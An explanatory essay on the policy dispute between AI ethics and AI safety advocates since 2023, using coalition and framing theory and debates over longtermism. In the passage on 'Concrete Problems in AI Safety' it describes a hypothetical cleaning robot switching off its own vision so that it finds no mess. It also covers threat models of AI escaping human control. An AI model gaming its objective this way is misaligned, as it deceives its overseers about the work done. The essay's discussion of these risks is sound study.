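# Why AI ethics and AI safety advocates split in policy debates, and where they act together

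## The two communities and the dispute of 2023

Two groups of researchers and advocates want governments to control artificial intelligence (AI) more tightly. The AI ethics community works mainly on fairness, accountability, labour, surveillance and who holds power over AI systems in use. The AI safety community works mainly on large-scale harm from people misusing AI, AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended, or humans losing control of those systems altogether. Members of both groups tend to favour outside audits, disclosure rules and legal liability for developers. Since 2023 they have also attacked each other in open letters, in newspapers and on social media, sometimes over documents that recommend much the same laws.

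### Where the two communities come from

AI safety started with an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He thought machines would one day be smart enough to improve themselves, and that the improved machines would find further improvements until they far surpassed human intelligence, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". The Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out to prevent a catastrophe of this kind, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) appeared in a book co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose own *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to a wide public. According to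 Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Bostrom holds that superintelligent AI could turn out so well or so badly that research on aligning it must come first, while Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and kill everyone.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), then the best-known technical agenda in AI safety, gave engineers a version of the problem they could work on. Amodei and colleagues, who were at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, deliberately left out superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They asked how an office-cleaning robot might go wrong. It might knock over a vase because that is faster (a negative side effect), or switch off its own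 vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might throw away someone's phone because its owners cannot check every decision (the problem of scalable oversight), put a wet mop in a socket while learning (unsafe exploration), or use habits learned in an office on a factory floor (distributional shift). They placed Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in a separate "futurist community". They also called research on privacy, fairness and misuse urgent and expected it to overlap usefully with their own.

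The ethics community formed around products already on sale. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis systems and found error rates up to 35% higher for darker-skinned women, according to *Warnings Ignored*, shewritesai's account of Gebru's career. The study came out at the first meeting of what is now the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which became the field's main venue. At the 2021 conference, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell presented "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They argued that a large language model strings words together from patterns in a vast amount of text without grasping what the words mean, and that readers who mistake its output for understanding will trust it too much. Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team when they wrote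 the paper in 2020, and both had left the company before the conference. Google pushed them out over the paper, according to *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, though the company says it accepted Gebru's resignation. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

The two fields differ in where their researchers work and how they talk. Safety researchers often work inside AI companies (one, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic) or at non-profits close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good. They speak of alignment, control and existential risk. Ethics researchers work in universities, in institutes such as DAIR and AI Now, and in companies' "responsible AI" teams. They call systems "sociotechnical", meaning that the machine cannot be understood apart from the people and institutions around it. According to Roytburg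 and Miller, when a system fails, safety researchers often suspect that someone specified the objective wrongly, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose interests the objective served.

### The pause letter and the reply

The open quarrel began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

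The letter also called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to help distinguish synthetic media from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want a ban on AI research in general or on products already in use. The letter's reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", and the first source in its notes was the Stochastic Parrots paper.

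On 31 March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a reply. They agreed with several recommendations, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had proposed these in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, and added that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not either. They objected to the talk of "powerful digital minds", which in their view exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from three existing harms: the exploitation of workers and mass taking of data for the profit of a few firms, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages public information, and the concentration of power. They blamed this emphasis on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and called it a dangerous ideology. They disliked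 the advice that society should "adapt" because they thought it made the race between companies look inevitable, when the companies were choosing to race for profit. They also criticised a footnote that listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, as if its harm were still hypothetical.

Gebru and colleagues wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted the people AI already affects most to have a say, such as migrants at automated borders, gig workers, artists, and the workers who filter disturbing output. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms from AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

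Little in these two sets of demands conflicts. Both include ways to identify synthetic media and liability for developers, and apart from the pause, it is hard to find a measure in one that a supporter of the other would have to reject. The writers disagreed about which danger to put first and whom to trust with the remedy. I think Gebru and colleagues overstated one point when they wrote that the letter dealt with none of the ongoing harms, since it covers propaganda, jobs and damage to democracy, though mostly as future harms. They were right that it leaves out exploited workers and taken data.

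Others criticized the letter for different reasons. Mitchell told Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could say what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserve serious attention, and that citing someone means claiming their support only for that one sentence. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) that a pause would do nothing about careless misinformation, unpaid use of art and writing, or leaks of personal data from existing products. Yudkowsky thought the letter too weak, and in an essay for Time he called for shutting down the development it wanted to pause. Mati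 recommended both the essay and the letter to newcomers in *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*.

The signatories were also a mixed group. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned 37 of them for Communications of the ACM and found that many neither expected a pause nor worried mainly about extinction. All 37 thought companies were deploying advanced AI dangerously fast. Many feared for jobs and distrusted the power of large technology firms, and some raised the abusive conditions in which people label training data, which was also a theme of the reply. These 37 people cannot represent all 31,810 names on the institute's page, but their answers show that people could sign without sharing the worldview that Gebru and colleagues attacked.

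### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single sentence, the signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no law or pause. According to the preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier for experts to voice this worry and to let them see how many others share it. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the centre said it also hoped to make the subject more acceptable to discuss.

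The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Other signatories included Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the harm that AI already does.

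Many ethics researchers objected mainly to the executives' names on the statement. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Bender said the statement looked like a media stunt that exaggerated the power of the companies' technology and drew attention away from bias, surveillance and exploited labour. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face called it misdirection that suited OpenAI's business model. Researchers have since tested this claim of distraction in experiments. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at Mozilla, asked why something had to threaten extinction to matter. The timing helped the critics, because a week earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the AI Act might lead the company to "cease operations" in the European Union.

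Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued against the statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a malicious or reckless person with AI's help could do anything a rogue AI could do, and much sooner, though they did not deny that an AI system might one day go rogue. They added that the executives who signed were best placed to use the technology to gather power. If existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they argued, the executives should shut their data centres at once. If the danger depends on an unpredictable scientific advance, as they thought most signatories believed, then risks that are already here should come first.

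A distant danger may still need early preparation, which weakens the dilemma. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, made a similar point in the press release, observing that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Lazar and colleagues partly accept this, since they too want institutions that can deal with new risks as people come to understand them. The two sides still disagree about how much weight to give distant risks relative to present ones, and about whether the executives could be trusted.

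The centre tried to narrow the gap. Its paper *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorsed two demands of the AI Now Institute, that developers of general-purpose AI should not escape liability through disclaimers and that regulators should scrutinise a model from its training data onwards. The centre supported both partly for its own safety reasons, including that closer oversight of training data would slow a dangerous race.

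### The opponents of binding rules

Both communities also face companies, investors and officials who want fewer binding rules than they do. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from the think tank ITIF, accepts that some worries about AI call for regulation. It recommends research funding or industry standards for others, and leaves the rest to existing law and to the adjustment of markets and society. Some people, who often call themselves effective accelerationists or "e/acc", go further and want AI development to speed up. US vice-president J. D. Vance warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

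Whether the two communities seem to be opponents or allies depends on where one places the AI companies. Bender read the events of May 2023 as a contest between elected regulators and corporations, in which talk of extinction served the corporations. On that reading, the safety community is on the industry's side, willingly or not. The pause letter's backers saw the same companies as racing each other in a way that governments might have to stop, which would put both communities on the side opposite industry. Altman's conduct gives some support to each reading, since he signed the extinction statement and threatened to leave Europe within the same month. The companies also did not act as one. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and The Decoder noted the absence of its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the company's policy of releasing models openly.

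### More than two camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the picture of two camps is a stereotype. In this stereotype, the "Ethics" camp cares about social harm, finds its causes in society and dismisses claims of rapid progress as hype, while the "Alignment" camp cares about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes those claims. They also point out that the usual labels are misleading. Bias is hardly a "near-term" problem if it will be around for decades, longtermism is a position in ethics, and a discriminatory policing tool is a safety problem for the people it targets.

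Bristow and colleagues argue more broadly that opinions about AI do not divide neatly into two sets. People disagree about how fast AI is advancing, whether companies gain from talk of extinction, whether developers should release powerful models openly, and how much anyone can steer the technology, and a person's answer to one of these questions often doesn't predict their answer to another. Security specialists, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries have their own concerns, and political loyalties don't match any of these divisions. Bristow and colleagues fear that if people keep describing two hostile camps, they will eventually form them.

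They acknowledge that the differences are real. They think the root disagreement may well be over how likely AI agents are to escape human control, and they also find differences in values and academic culture. They argue from examples and know of no comprehensive map of opinion. They also withhold some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check everything they report about the conflict.

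It is easy to find people between the two communities, though. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the pause letter cited, objected to the letter, but she has argued in her own research that present-day AI can worsen existential threats such as nuclear war. Luccioni, who called the May statement misdirection, and Bengio, who signed it, both co-authored *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024).

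*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) keeps the safety community's agenda but explains failures in the manner of the ethics community. Writing from AI Now, an ethics institute, Raji and Dobbe compared three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues had named with real failures. One failure was the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. This looks like a lack of supervision in the vocabulary of AI safety, because the operator was looking at a phone. But Uber had given managers a way to monitor its operators, and the managers rarely used it. US accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe concluded that the safety field's terms describe part of what goes wrong but leave out the organisation around the machine.

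A few such people do not refute the two-camp picture, since any two separate groups will have some members who cross between them. Whether the picture is accurate depends on how many there are, whether they have influence when a legislature considers a bill, and whether people within each community work together for years to change the law or only sign the same letters. The two communities may be coalitions competing to shape the same laws, two wings of one movement for stricter rules, or a looser collection of people who agree on some measures and fight over others.

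## What coalition and framing theory predict

Political scientists can use the Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF) to tell opposing coalitions from two wings of one movement. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created it in the 1980s to explain how policy develops over ten years or more in disputes where people disagree about technical facts as well as goals. Scholars have applied, criticised and revised it ever since. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, edited by Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025), collects recent case studies, and a few researchers now apply the framework to AI policy.

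### How the framework works

The basic unit is the policy subsystem, made up of the actors and institutions that regularly deal with one policy issue in one territory. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt count anyone who tries to influence the issue as an actor, including scientists and journalists. Subsystems overlap, and small ones sit inside larger ones, as a town's water policy sits inside its region's. Brussels and Washington therefore have different AI policy subsystems, and two groups could be allies in one and rivals in the other.

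Nobody in a subsystem can take in all the relevant information, so people filter it through what they already believe. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith distinguished three levels of belief. A deep core belief is a basic moral or factual conviction that spans policy issues and rarely changes, such as a view of how far the state should intervene in society. A policy core belief is a view about one policy issue, such as what the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts or who should decide. A secondary aspect is a view about a particular instrument or detail, such as the rate of a tax, and can change through evidence or bargaining. The theory predicts that people under pressure will give up secondary aspects before they admit any weakness in their policy core.

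An advocacy coalition is a set of actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their political activity. Organisations that agree but never work together are not a coalition, nor are those that sign the same letter for unrelated reasons. Coordination can be weak, such as exchanging information, or strong, such as drawing up a plan and carrying it out together. Researchers usually find one to five coalitions in a policy subsystem.

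Much of the theory depends on the belief homophily hypothesis, that actors choose partners with similar beliefs, since people who already agree can coordinate with less effort. Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, tested the hypothesis on Swiss climate policy at three points between 2004 and 2022. They identified partnerships from surveys and beliefs from what each organisation wrote in government consultations. Organisations tended to choose partners who shared their beliefs, but partners also came to think more alike, even on policy core beliefs. If that holds for AI, the scarcity of partnerships between the two communities may be a cause of their disagreement as well as a result of it.

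Fear of an opponent also holds a coalition together. People remember losses better than gains, and Sabatier and his colleagues argued that this contributes to the devil shift, the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Anyone who overrates the other side's power will also overrate the danger of doing nothing. Some of the accusations that the two AI communities have traded since 2023 look like examples of the devil shift, so the bitterness of their quarrel is poor evidence that they disagree deeply.

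ACF scholars expect allies and opponents to stay much the same for a decade or so when policy core beliefs are in dispute, though some studies have found coalition members defecting. They also expect leaders of groups that exist for a cause to have less freedom to compromise than leaders of groups that serve their members' material interests. Most organisations in both AI communities exist for a cause, so their leaders may find it harder to compromise than trade association leaders would.

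People in a coalition can still change their minds lastingly through experience, which ACF scholars call policy-oriented learning. Rivals should learn most from each other when conflict is moderate, because in a mild dispute they attend to other things and in a fierce one they defend their positions. They should also learn more when they meet in a forum that is too prestigious to ignore and governed by professional norms, and when measurement can settle the question. On this reasoning, the two AI communities should find it easier to agree about error rates in face-analysis software than about the chance that a future system escapes human control. The evidence on learning between rivals is mixed. In a study of Danish pharmacy policy, opponents learned from each other even about their policy core beliefs, which the theory does not predict.

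Policy brokers are people who mainly want to keep conflict within limits and reach a reasonable solution. They can work for any kind of organisation, and researchers have to identify them by what they do. New evidence that convinces neither coalition can still affect a law if it convinces the brokers.

Major policy changes need learning, a negotiated agreement or a shock. The shock may come from outside the subsystem, such as a change of government, or from inside it, such as an accident with an AI system. Either kind can bring a coalition new members and money or discredit the coalition in power, and people assign more blame after an internal shock. None of the three is enough alone, because a coalition has to exploit the opportunity. Rivals are most likely to negotiate in a "hurting stalemate", when both find the present situation unacceptable and neither has anywhere else to take its case.

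### Framing and belief

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its causes, harms and remedies stand out over others. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy. US news reports on foreign civil wars during the cold war often did all four. They treated the war as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheist aggressors and recommended that the United States support the other side.

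Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would certainly save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72%. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same choice by the number of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, only 22% chose it.

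Frames and policy core beliefs are easy to confuse because they deal with much the same subjects. A frame is a choice of emphasis, so a campaigner can change it to suit the audience while her beliefs stay the same. For example, she can present an AI bill as consumer protection to one committee and as national security to another. The distinction is not always clear, because Entman also uses "frame" for the mental habits that guide writers and readers.

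A frame does not always persuade its audience. Entman observes that someone strongly committed to civil liberties might reject mandatory AIDS testing even when a pollster presents it purely as a public health matter. An open letter is therefore good evidence of how its writers frame AI, weaker evidence of what they believe, and no evidence of what its readers concluded.

What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, US news presented a choice between immediate war and sanctions with war probably later, and rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. The distraction claim, that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to the harm AI does now, concerns this kind of omission.

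### Policy subsystems that are still forming

Most ACF research covers long-established policy issues, but AI policy is young. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) examines subsystems so new that their actors, beliefs and responsible authorities are not yet settled. In a nascent subsystem, the issue is new or seen in a new way, there is no policy yet or only a single recent one, and it is unclear which level of government should act. Maturity is a matter of degree. In 2023, the regulators proposed in the pause letter did not yet exist, whereas the European Union now has an AI Act and is presumably further along.

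If an older subsystem absorbs a new issue, the old coalitions carry over. If the issue forms a subsystem of its own, Ingold and colleagues expect loose beliefs and "coalitions of convenience". An organisation's policy core beliefs should only weakly predict which instruments it prefers, so organisations that agree on one may disagree on the other. Agreement on instruments should shape who works with whom at least as much as policy core beliefs do. Organisations are also expected to work with partners outside their own belief group at least as much as with those inside it.

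Ingold and colleagues tested these expectations by surveying organisations on three Swiss issues. In 2014, 22 of 41 organisations responded on fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel. In 2022, 47 of 66 responded on food waste and 37 of 59 on antimicrobial resistance. Each organisation rated the priority of aims such as economic efficiency or environmental protection, which the researchers treated as policy core beliefs, and then rated possible policy instruments. A clustering program split the organisations into two groups by their priorities and, separately, into two groups by their views on instruments.

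On fracking, the organisations split differently by priorities than by policy instruments. Six organisations, mostly green and left-wing, had different priorities from the other 16. But when the program sorted by instruments, it put four organisations that opposed a ban in one group and the six in another with the remaining twelve, which also wanted restrictions but did not share their priorities.

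On both food waste and antimicrobial resistance, the organisations largely agreed about aims but disagreed about instruments. On food waste they divided into groups of 32 and 15 by priorities, and 21 and 26 by instruments. On antimicrobial resistance the groups were 30 and 7 by priorities, and 32 and 5 by instruments. The five dissenters were associations of farmers, meat producers, pharmacists and vets that opposed market-based measures. Beliefs were as loose as Ingold and colleagues had expected, though less so on fracking than on the two national issues.

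Organisations also worked across these lines. Members of the large group that wanted fracking restrictions reported ties with 30% of their possible partners inside the group and 36% of those in the small group that opposed a ban. On antimicrobial resistance, the five dissenters had 35% of the possible ties to one another and 24% of those to the majority. Majority members had only 16% of the possible ties to one another.

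It is less clear whether instruments shaped cooperation as much as policy core beliefs did. Ingold and colleagues find no support for this on food waste in their results, yet they cite food waste in their conclusion as the example that confirms it. Within the two groups based on priorities, 29% and 17% of possible ties existed, against 20% and 30% within the groups based on instruments. These figures are close to equal, which is enough to support an expectation worded as "at least as much".

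The samples are small, however. The four organisations that opposed a fracking ban had twelve possible ties among them, so their density of 58% represents only seven ties. The fracking survey asked about exchanging information and the other two asked about collaboration, which makes the densities hard to compare across surveys. Ingold and colleagues also had no mature subsystem to compare with, so they cannot tell how much of this looseness is due to the subsystems being new.

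### Agreement on instruments in US climate policy

Groups can also agree on policy instruments in an old and hostile dispute. *Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs and Climate Change Policy in the United States* analyses the six most common beliefs in 1,410 statements by 332 organisations, coded from three national newspapers in 2007 and 2008. Three were general: that human-caused climate change is real, that the environment matters more than the economy, and that government should regulate industry's emissions. The other three were about instruments: cap and trade (a limit on total emissions, with permits that companies can buy and sell), stricter efficiency standards for cars, and more renewable energy.

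The researchers linked two organisations whenever both agreed or both disagreed with the same belief. They then looked for the grouping with the highest modularity, Q:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between organisations i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of i's links, and m is the total strength of all links in the network. The last term is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Q is high when organisations have stronger links within their groups than chance would produce. Researchers usually take a value above 0.4 to mean that the groups are real.

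The general beliefs gave a value of 0.474 and three coalitions. The economy coalition, centred on the Republican Party, the Bush administration and fossil-fuel companies, made 97% of the statements that denied climate science. The ecology coalition, which included the Democratic Party, state governments and environmental groups, made 98% of the statements in favour of regulating industry. Universities made up most of the science coalition. The instruments gave a value of only 0.265 and no coalitions. Of the organisations that discussed each instrument, 80% supported cap and trade, 73% supported car standards and 89% supported renewable energy.

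Cap and trade offered environmental groups a law that could cut emissions and offered businesses a market mechanism that many of them preferred to a carbon tax. In January 2007, ten companies joined environmental groups to press for federal action to cut emissions. The agreement did not last. A cap-and-trade bill passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate, after which support waned and the opposition regrouped.

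The researchers chose these two years because some consensus was forming, so the result shows that such agreement is possible, not that it is usual. They also measured what organisations told newspapers, and those statements may be strategic. Duke Energy, for example, backed the search for common ground on cap and trade while seeking permits for new coal plants.

Other studies often put the scientists and environmental groups in one coalition. They came out as two here because the scientists talked about evidence and the environmental groups about policy. Two groups that talk about different things will look separate in such a network even if neither disputes anything the other says. The same could happen in a network study of the AI dispute, because the AI ethics and AI safety communities mostly talk about different harms.

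### Objections to the framework

A common complaint about the ACF is that researchers cannot reliably tell its levels of belief apart. Sabatier and Weible counted specific instruments among policy core beliefs in a study of marine reserves in California, while Karin Ingold classed instruments as secondary in a study of Swiss climate policy. In a single article, Kammerer and Ingold give state intervention as an example of a deep core belief and also include it among their seven policy core beliefs about climate. They can reply that a policy core belief is often a deep core belief applied to a particular issue, but then a researcher who sees only the application cannot know which level it belongs to.

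The US climate researchers' solution is to stop classing instruments in advance. An instrument belongs to the policy core if it divides organisations into coalitions, as instruments did in German pension policy, and is secondary if it doesn't. This is practical but risks being circular. If "policy core" just means whatever divides coalitions, no evidence could show that coalitions divide over something else. It is safer to class a belief by its content first and then look at behaviour, such as whether people gave the belief up in a negotiation.

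Critics have also long held that ACF studies neglect self-interest. In *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, Pechmann and Hinkel (2026) respond by adding "material beliefs" to the framework to explain how self-interested actors deal with those who pursue broader social goals. Supporters of resource dependency theory go further, arguing that organisations choose partners mainly for their influence and other resources. *Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs and Climate Change Policy in the United States* reports that Simon Matti and Annica Sandström tested the two theories against each other and found that beliefs mattered more. The balance may differ between subsystems, since shared beliefs seem to predict cooperation best where conflict is high.

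*Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026) presents a newer challenge, arguing that emotion can tie people to a coalition before they share its beliefs, or without their sharing them at all. If so, a researcher who felt insulted in the quarrels of 2023 might avoid a group whose proposals she accepts, and a study of beliefs alone would not explain why.

### What each explanation predicts for AI

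If the split between the two AI communities rests on deep core beliefs, their members should also disagree along the same lines about other issues, such as foreign aid or how much to spend for the benefit of people not yet born. News about AI should hardly change their positions. A member of the ethics community who became convinced that dangerous systems were five years away would still object to how the safety community ranks harms. Members of both communities might support the same bill, but for reasons that the other side considers irrelevant.

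If the split rests on policy core beliefs, people with the same general morals could take opposite sides because they see AI differently. The same organisations should take the same sides on successive bills for about a decade, and most of them should work with partners in their own community. They could still agree on policy instruments, as organisations did on cap and trade, but they should disagree when a bill determines whose welfare counts or who decides. Evidence should slowly change some minds.

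The two communities might also share the policy core belief that matters most in a legislature, for instance that governments must be able to overrule AI companies. They would then belong to one coalition opposing industry, even while disagreeing about which harms should take priority. Joint work over several years, such as drafting amendments or planning hearings together, would be evidence of such a coalition. Similar public statements would not be enough.

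If the communities are mainly competing for resources such as money and attention, hostility between them should grow when they want the same grants or the same few seats at a hearing, and shrink when each has its own. Groups with identical beliefs should also fight if they depend on the same donors. People should disagree less in anonymous surveys than in public, and some people's tone should shift when they move to a new employer.

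This explanation is hard to separate from the other two because funders tend to choose people who already agree with them. A dispute over money can also turn into a dispute over beliefs. If working together makes people think more alike, as Kammerer and Ingold found, the beliefs of rivals who avoid each other for years may diverge further.

The Swiss cases suggest that coalitions may not have settled yet. If so, an organisation's view of the harms would not reliably predict which instruments it supports, and its partners would change from one bill to the next. Coalitions should become more stable as legislatures pass laws and regulators start work, so evidence from 2023 may not apply well to later years.

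### A test for any single disagreement

Most disagreements between the communities can be classified by asking four questions. They work best in this order, because competition can look like a dispute about almost anything.

1. Would the disagreement fade if neither side could gain attention, money or influence from it? If so, it is a strategic difference, a category that the three levels of the ACF do not include.
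2. Do the same people disagree in the same way about issues that have nothing to do with AI? If so, it is a difference in deep core beliefs.
3. Is it about what the problem with AI is, what causes it, whose welfare counts or who should decide? If so, it is a difference in policy core beliefs.
4. Is it about a particular instrument or detail, and could evidence or a bargain settle it? If so, it is a difference over a secondary aspect.

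Question 1 is the hardest because nobody can remove the incentives to see what happens. The best substitutes are to study cases where incentives change anyway, such as through a new funder or a new job, and to compare what people say in public with what they say in confidence.

A dispute about a policy instrument can also conceal a larger disagreement about who should decide. Suppose somebody objects to a plan to license AI developers. If she would accept it with a higher threshold or lower fees, the disagreement is secondary. If she rejects every version, she probably objects to whoever would issue the licences.

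## Which disagreements are deep and which could change

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries about AI "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites this as an example of how people keep the two kinds of worry apart. Someone who disagrees with Hinton might think that machines will never become powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence, that nobody has good evidence that they will, or that AI companies are the real danger. She might also think that people suffering now should come first, whatever happens later. New evidence could settle some of these disagreements within a few years, but others will probably not be settled in the lifetimes of the people involved.

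### How much future people count

Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Kasirzadeh defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction or of an "unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". Most of that potential belongs to people who do not exist yet. Longtermists in the AI safety community argue that it makes no moral difference when a person lives, so if humanity could have a very long future, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal.

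The ethics community's best answer is about what people owe one another. A woman whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit has a claim against whoever runs it, but nobody has yet wronged a person who may live in a thousand years. Critics of the safety community fear that fairness will have to wait until somebody has dealt with every speculative danger, which Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice". Safety advocates can reply that extinction would also kill everyone the ethics community wants to protect.

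Bristow and colleagues describe the values behind safety research as mainly utilitarian, aimed at the interests of the greatest number, including future generations. They find that ethics research gives priority to the people who carry the heaviest burdens now. Anyone who holds either view should also apply it to other issues, such as nuclear waste or foreign aid, so this is a difference in deep core beliefs.

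This difference is easy to exaggerate, though. Bristow and colleagues inferred these values from what each field studies, and did not ask researchers how they would weigh one generation against another. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that concern about unequal harm to the climate and environment appeared mostly in the ethics papers. Much of that harm will fall on people who are not yet born, so ethics researchers do not ignore the future.

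### A calculation with only the living

The two communities could disagree about priorities even if neither cared about future generations, because they could still differ on how likely AI is to kill everyone alive today. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-ten-million chance amounts to 800.

Suppose a government can pay for only one of two programmes. The first fixes faulty medical software and will certainly save 1,000 lives. The second cuts the chance of human extinction by a tenth. If that chance is p, the second programme saves 0.1 × p × 8 billion lives on average, which is more than 1,000 whenever p is above about one in 800,000. Someone who puts p at 1% expects the second programme to save 8 million lives and will choose it, while someone who puts p at one in ten million expects it to save only 80 and will choose to fix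 the software.

Now suppose that extinction would also prevent 8 trillion future lives, and that each of these counts as much as a life today.

| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only the living | Expected lives saved, counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | about 8 billion |
| One in ten million | 80 | about 80,000 |

The medical software is the higher priority only if the chance of extinction is tiny and future people do not count. Someone who accepts the 1% estimate can therefore put extinction first without accepting longtermism. Whether future people count changes the decision only for those who think extinction is very unlikely, which may be why arguments about longtermism so often fail to persuade.

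This arithmetic leaves out much that the ethics community cares about. It counts 800 deaths scattered around the world the same as 800 deaths in one poor district, and it doesn't count a wrongful arrest or a lost job at all, because it includes only deaths. It also leaves out responsibility. A company that sells a faulty product owes something to the people it injures, even if the money spent on them would save more lives elsewhere.

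The probabilities are also unreliable. Kasirzadeh points out that data about unprecedented risks are scarce, and the two estimates above differ by a factor of 100,000, with no record of past cases to check them against. Averaging them does not help much. Someone who gives the lower figure a 99% chance of being right and the higher one 1% gets an average of about 800,000 deaths, nearly all of them from the estimate she considers almost certainly wrong. A safety advocate may conclude that even sceptics should worry, while a critic may conclude that this method lets whoever proposes the most alarming number set the priorities.

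### Whether uncontrollable systems are coming

As Bristow and colleagues noted, the dispute may stem partly from disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products and getting people to adopt them are separate processes, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen, so large effects on the economy and society should take decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI, and they consider "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, incoherent.

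In the same month, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. The group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that AI will start to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years. The group expects the resulting models to be so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for thinking AI cannot do certain things will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor have admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

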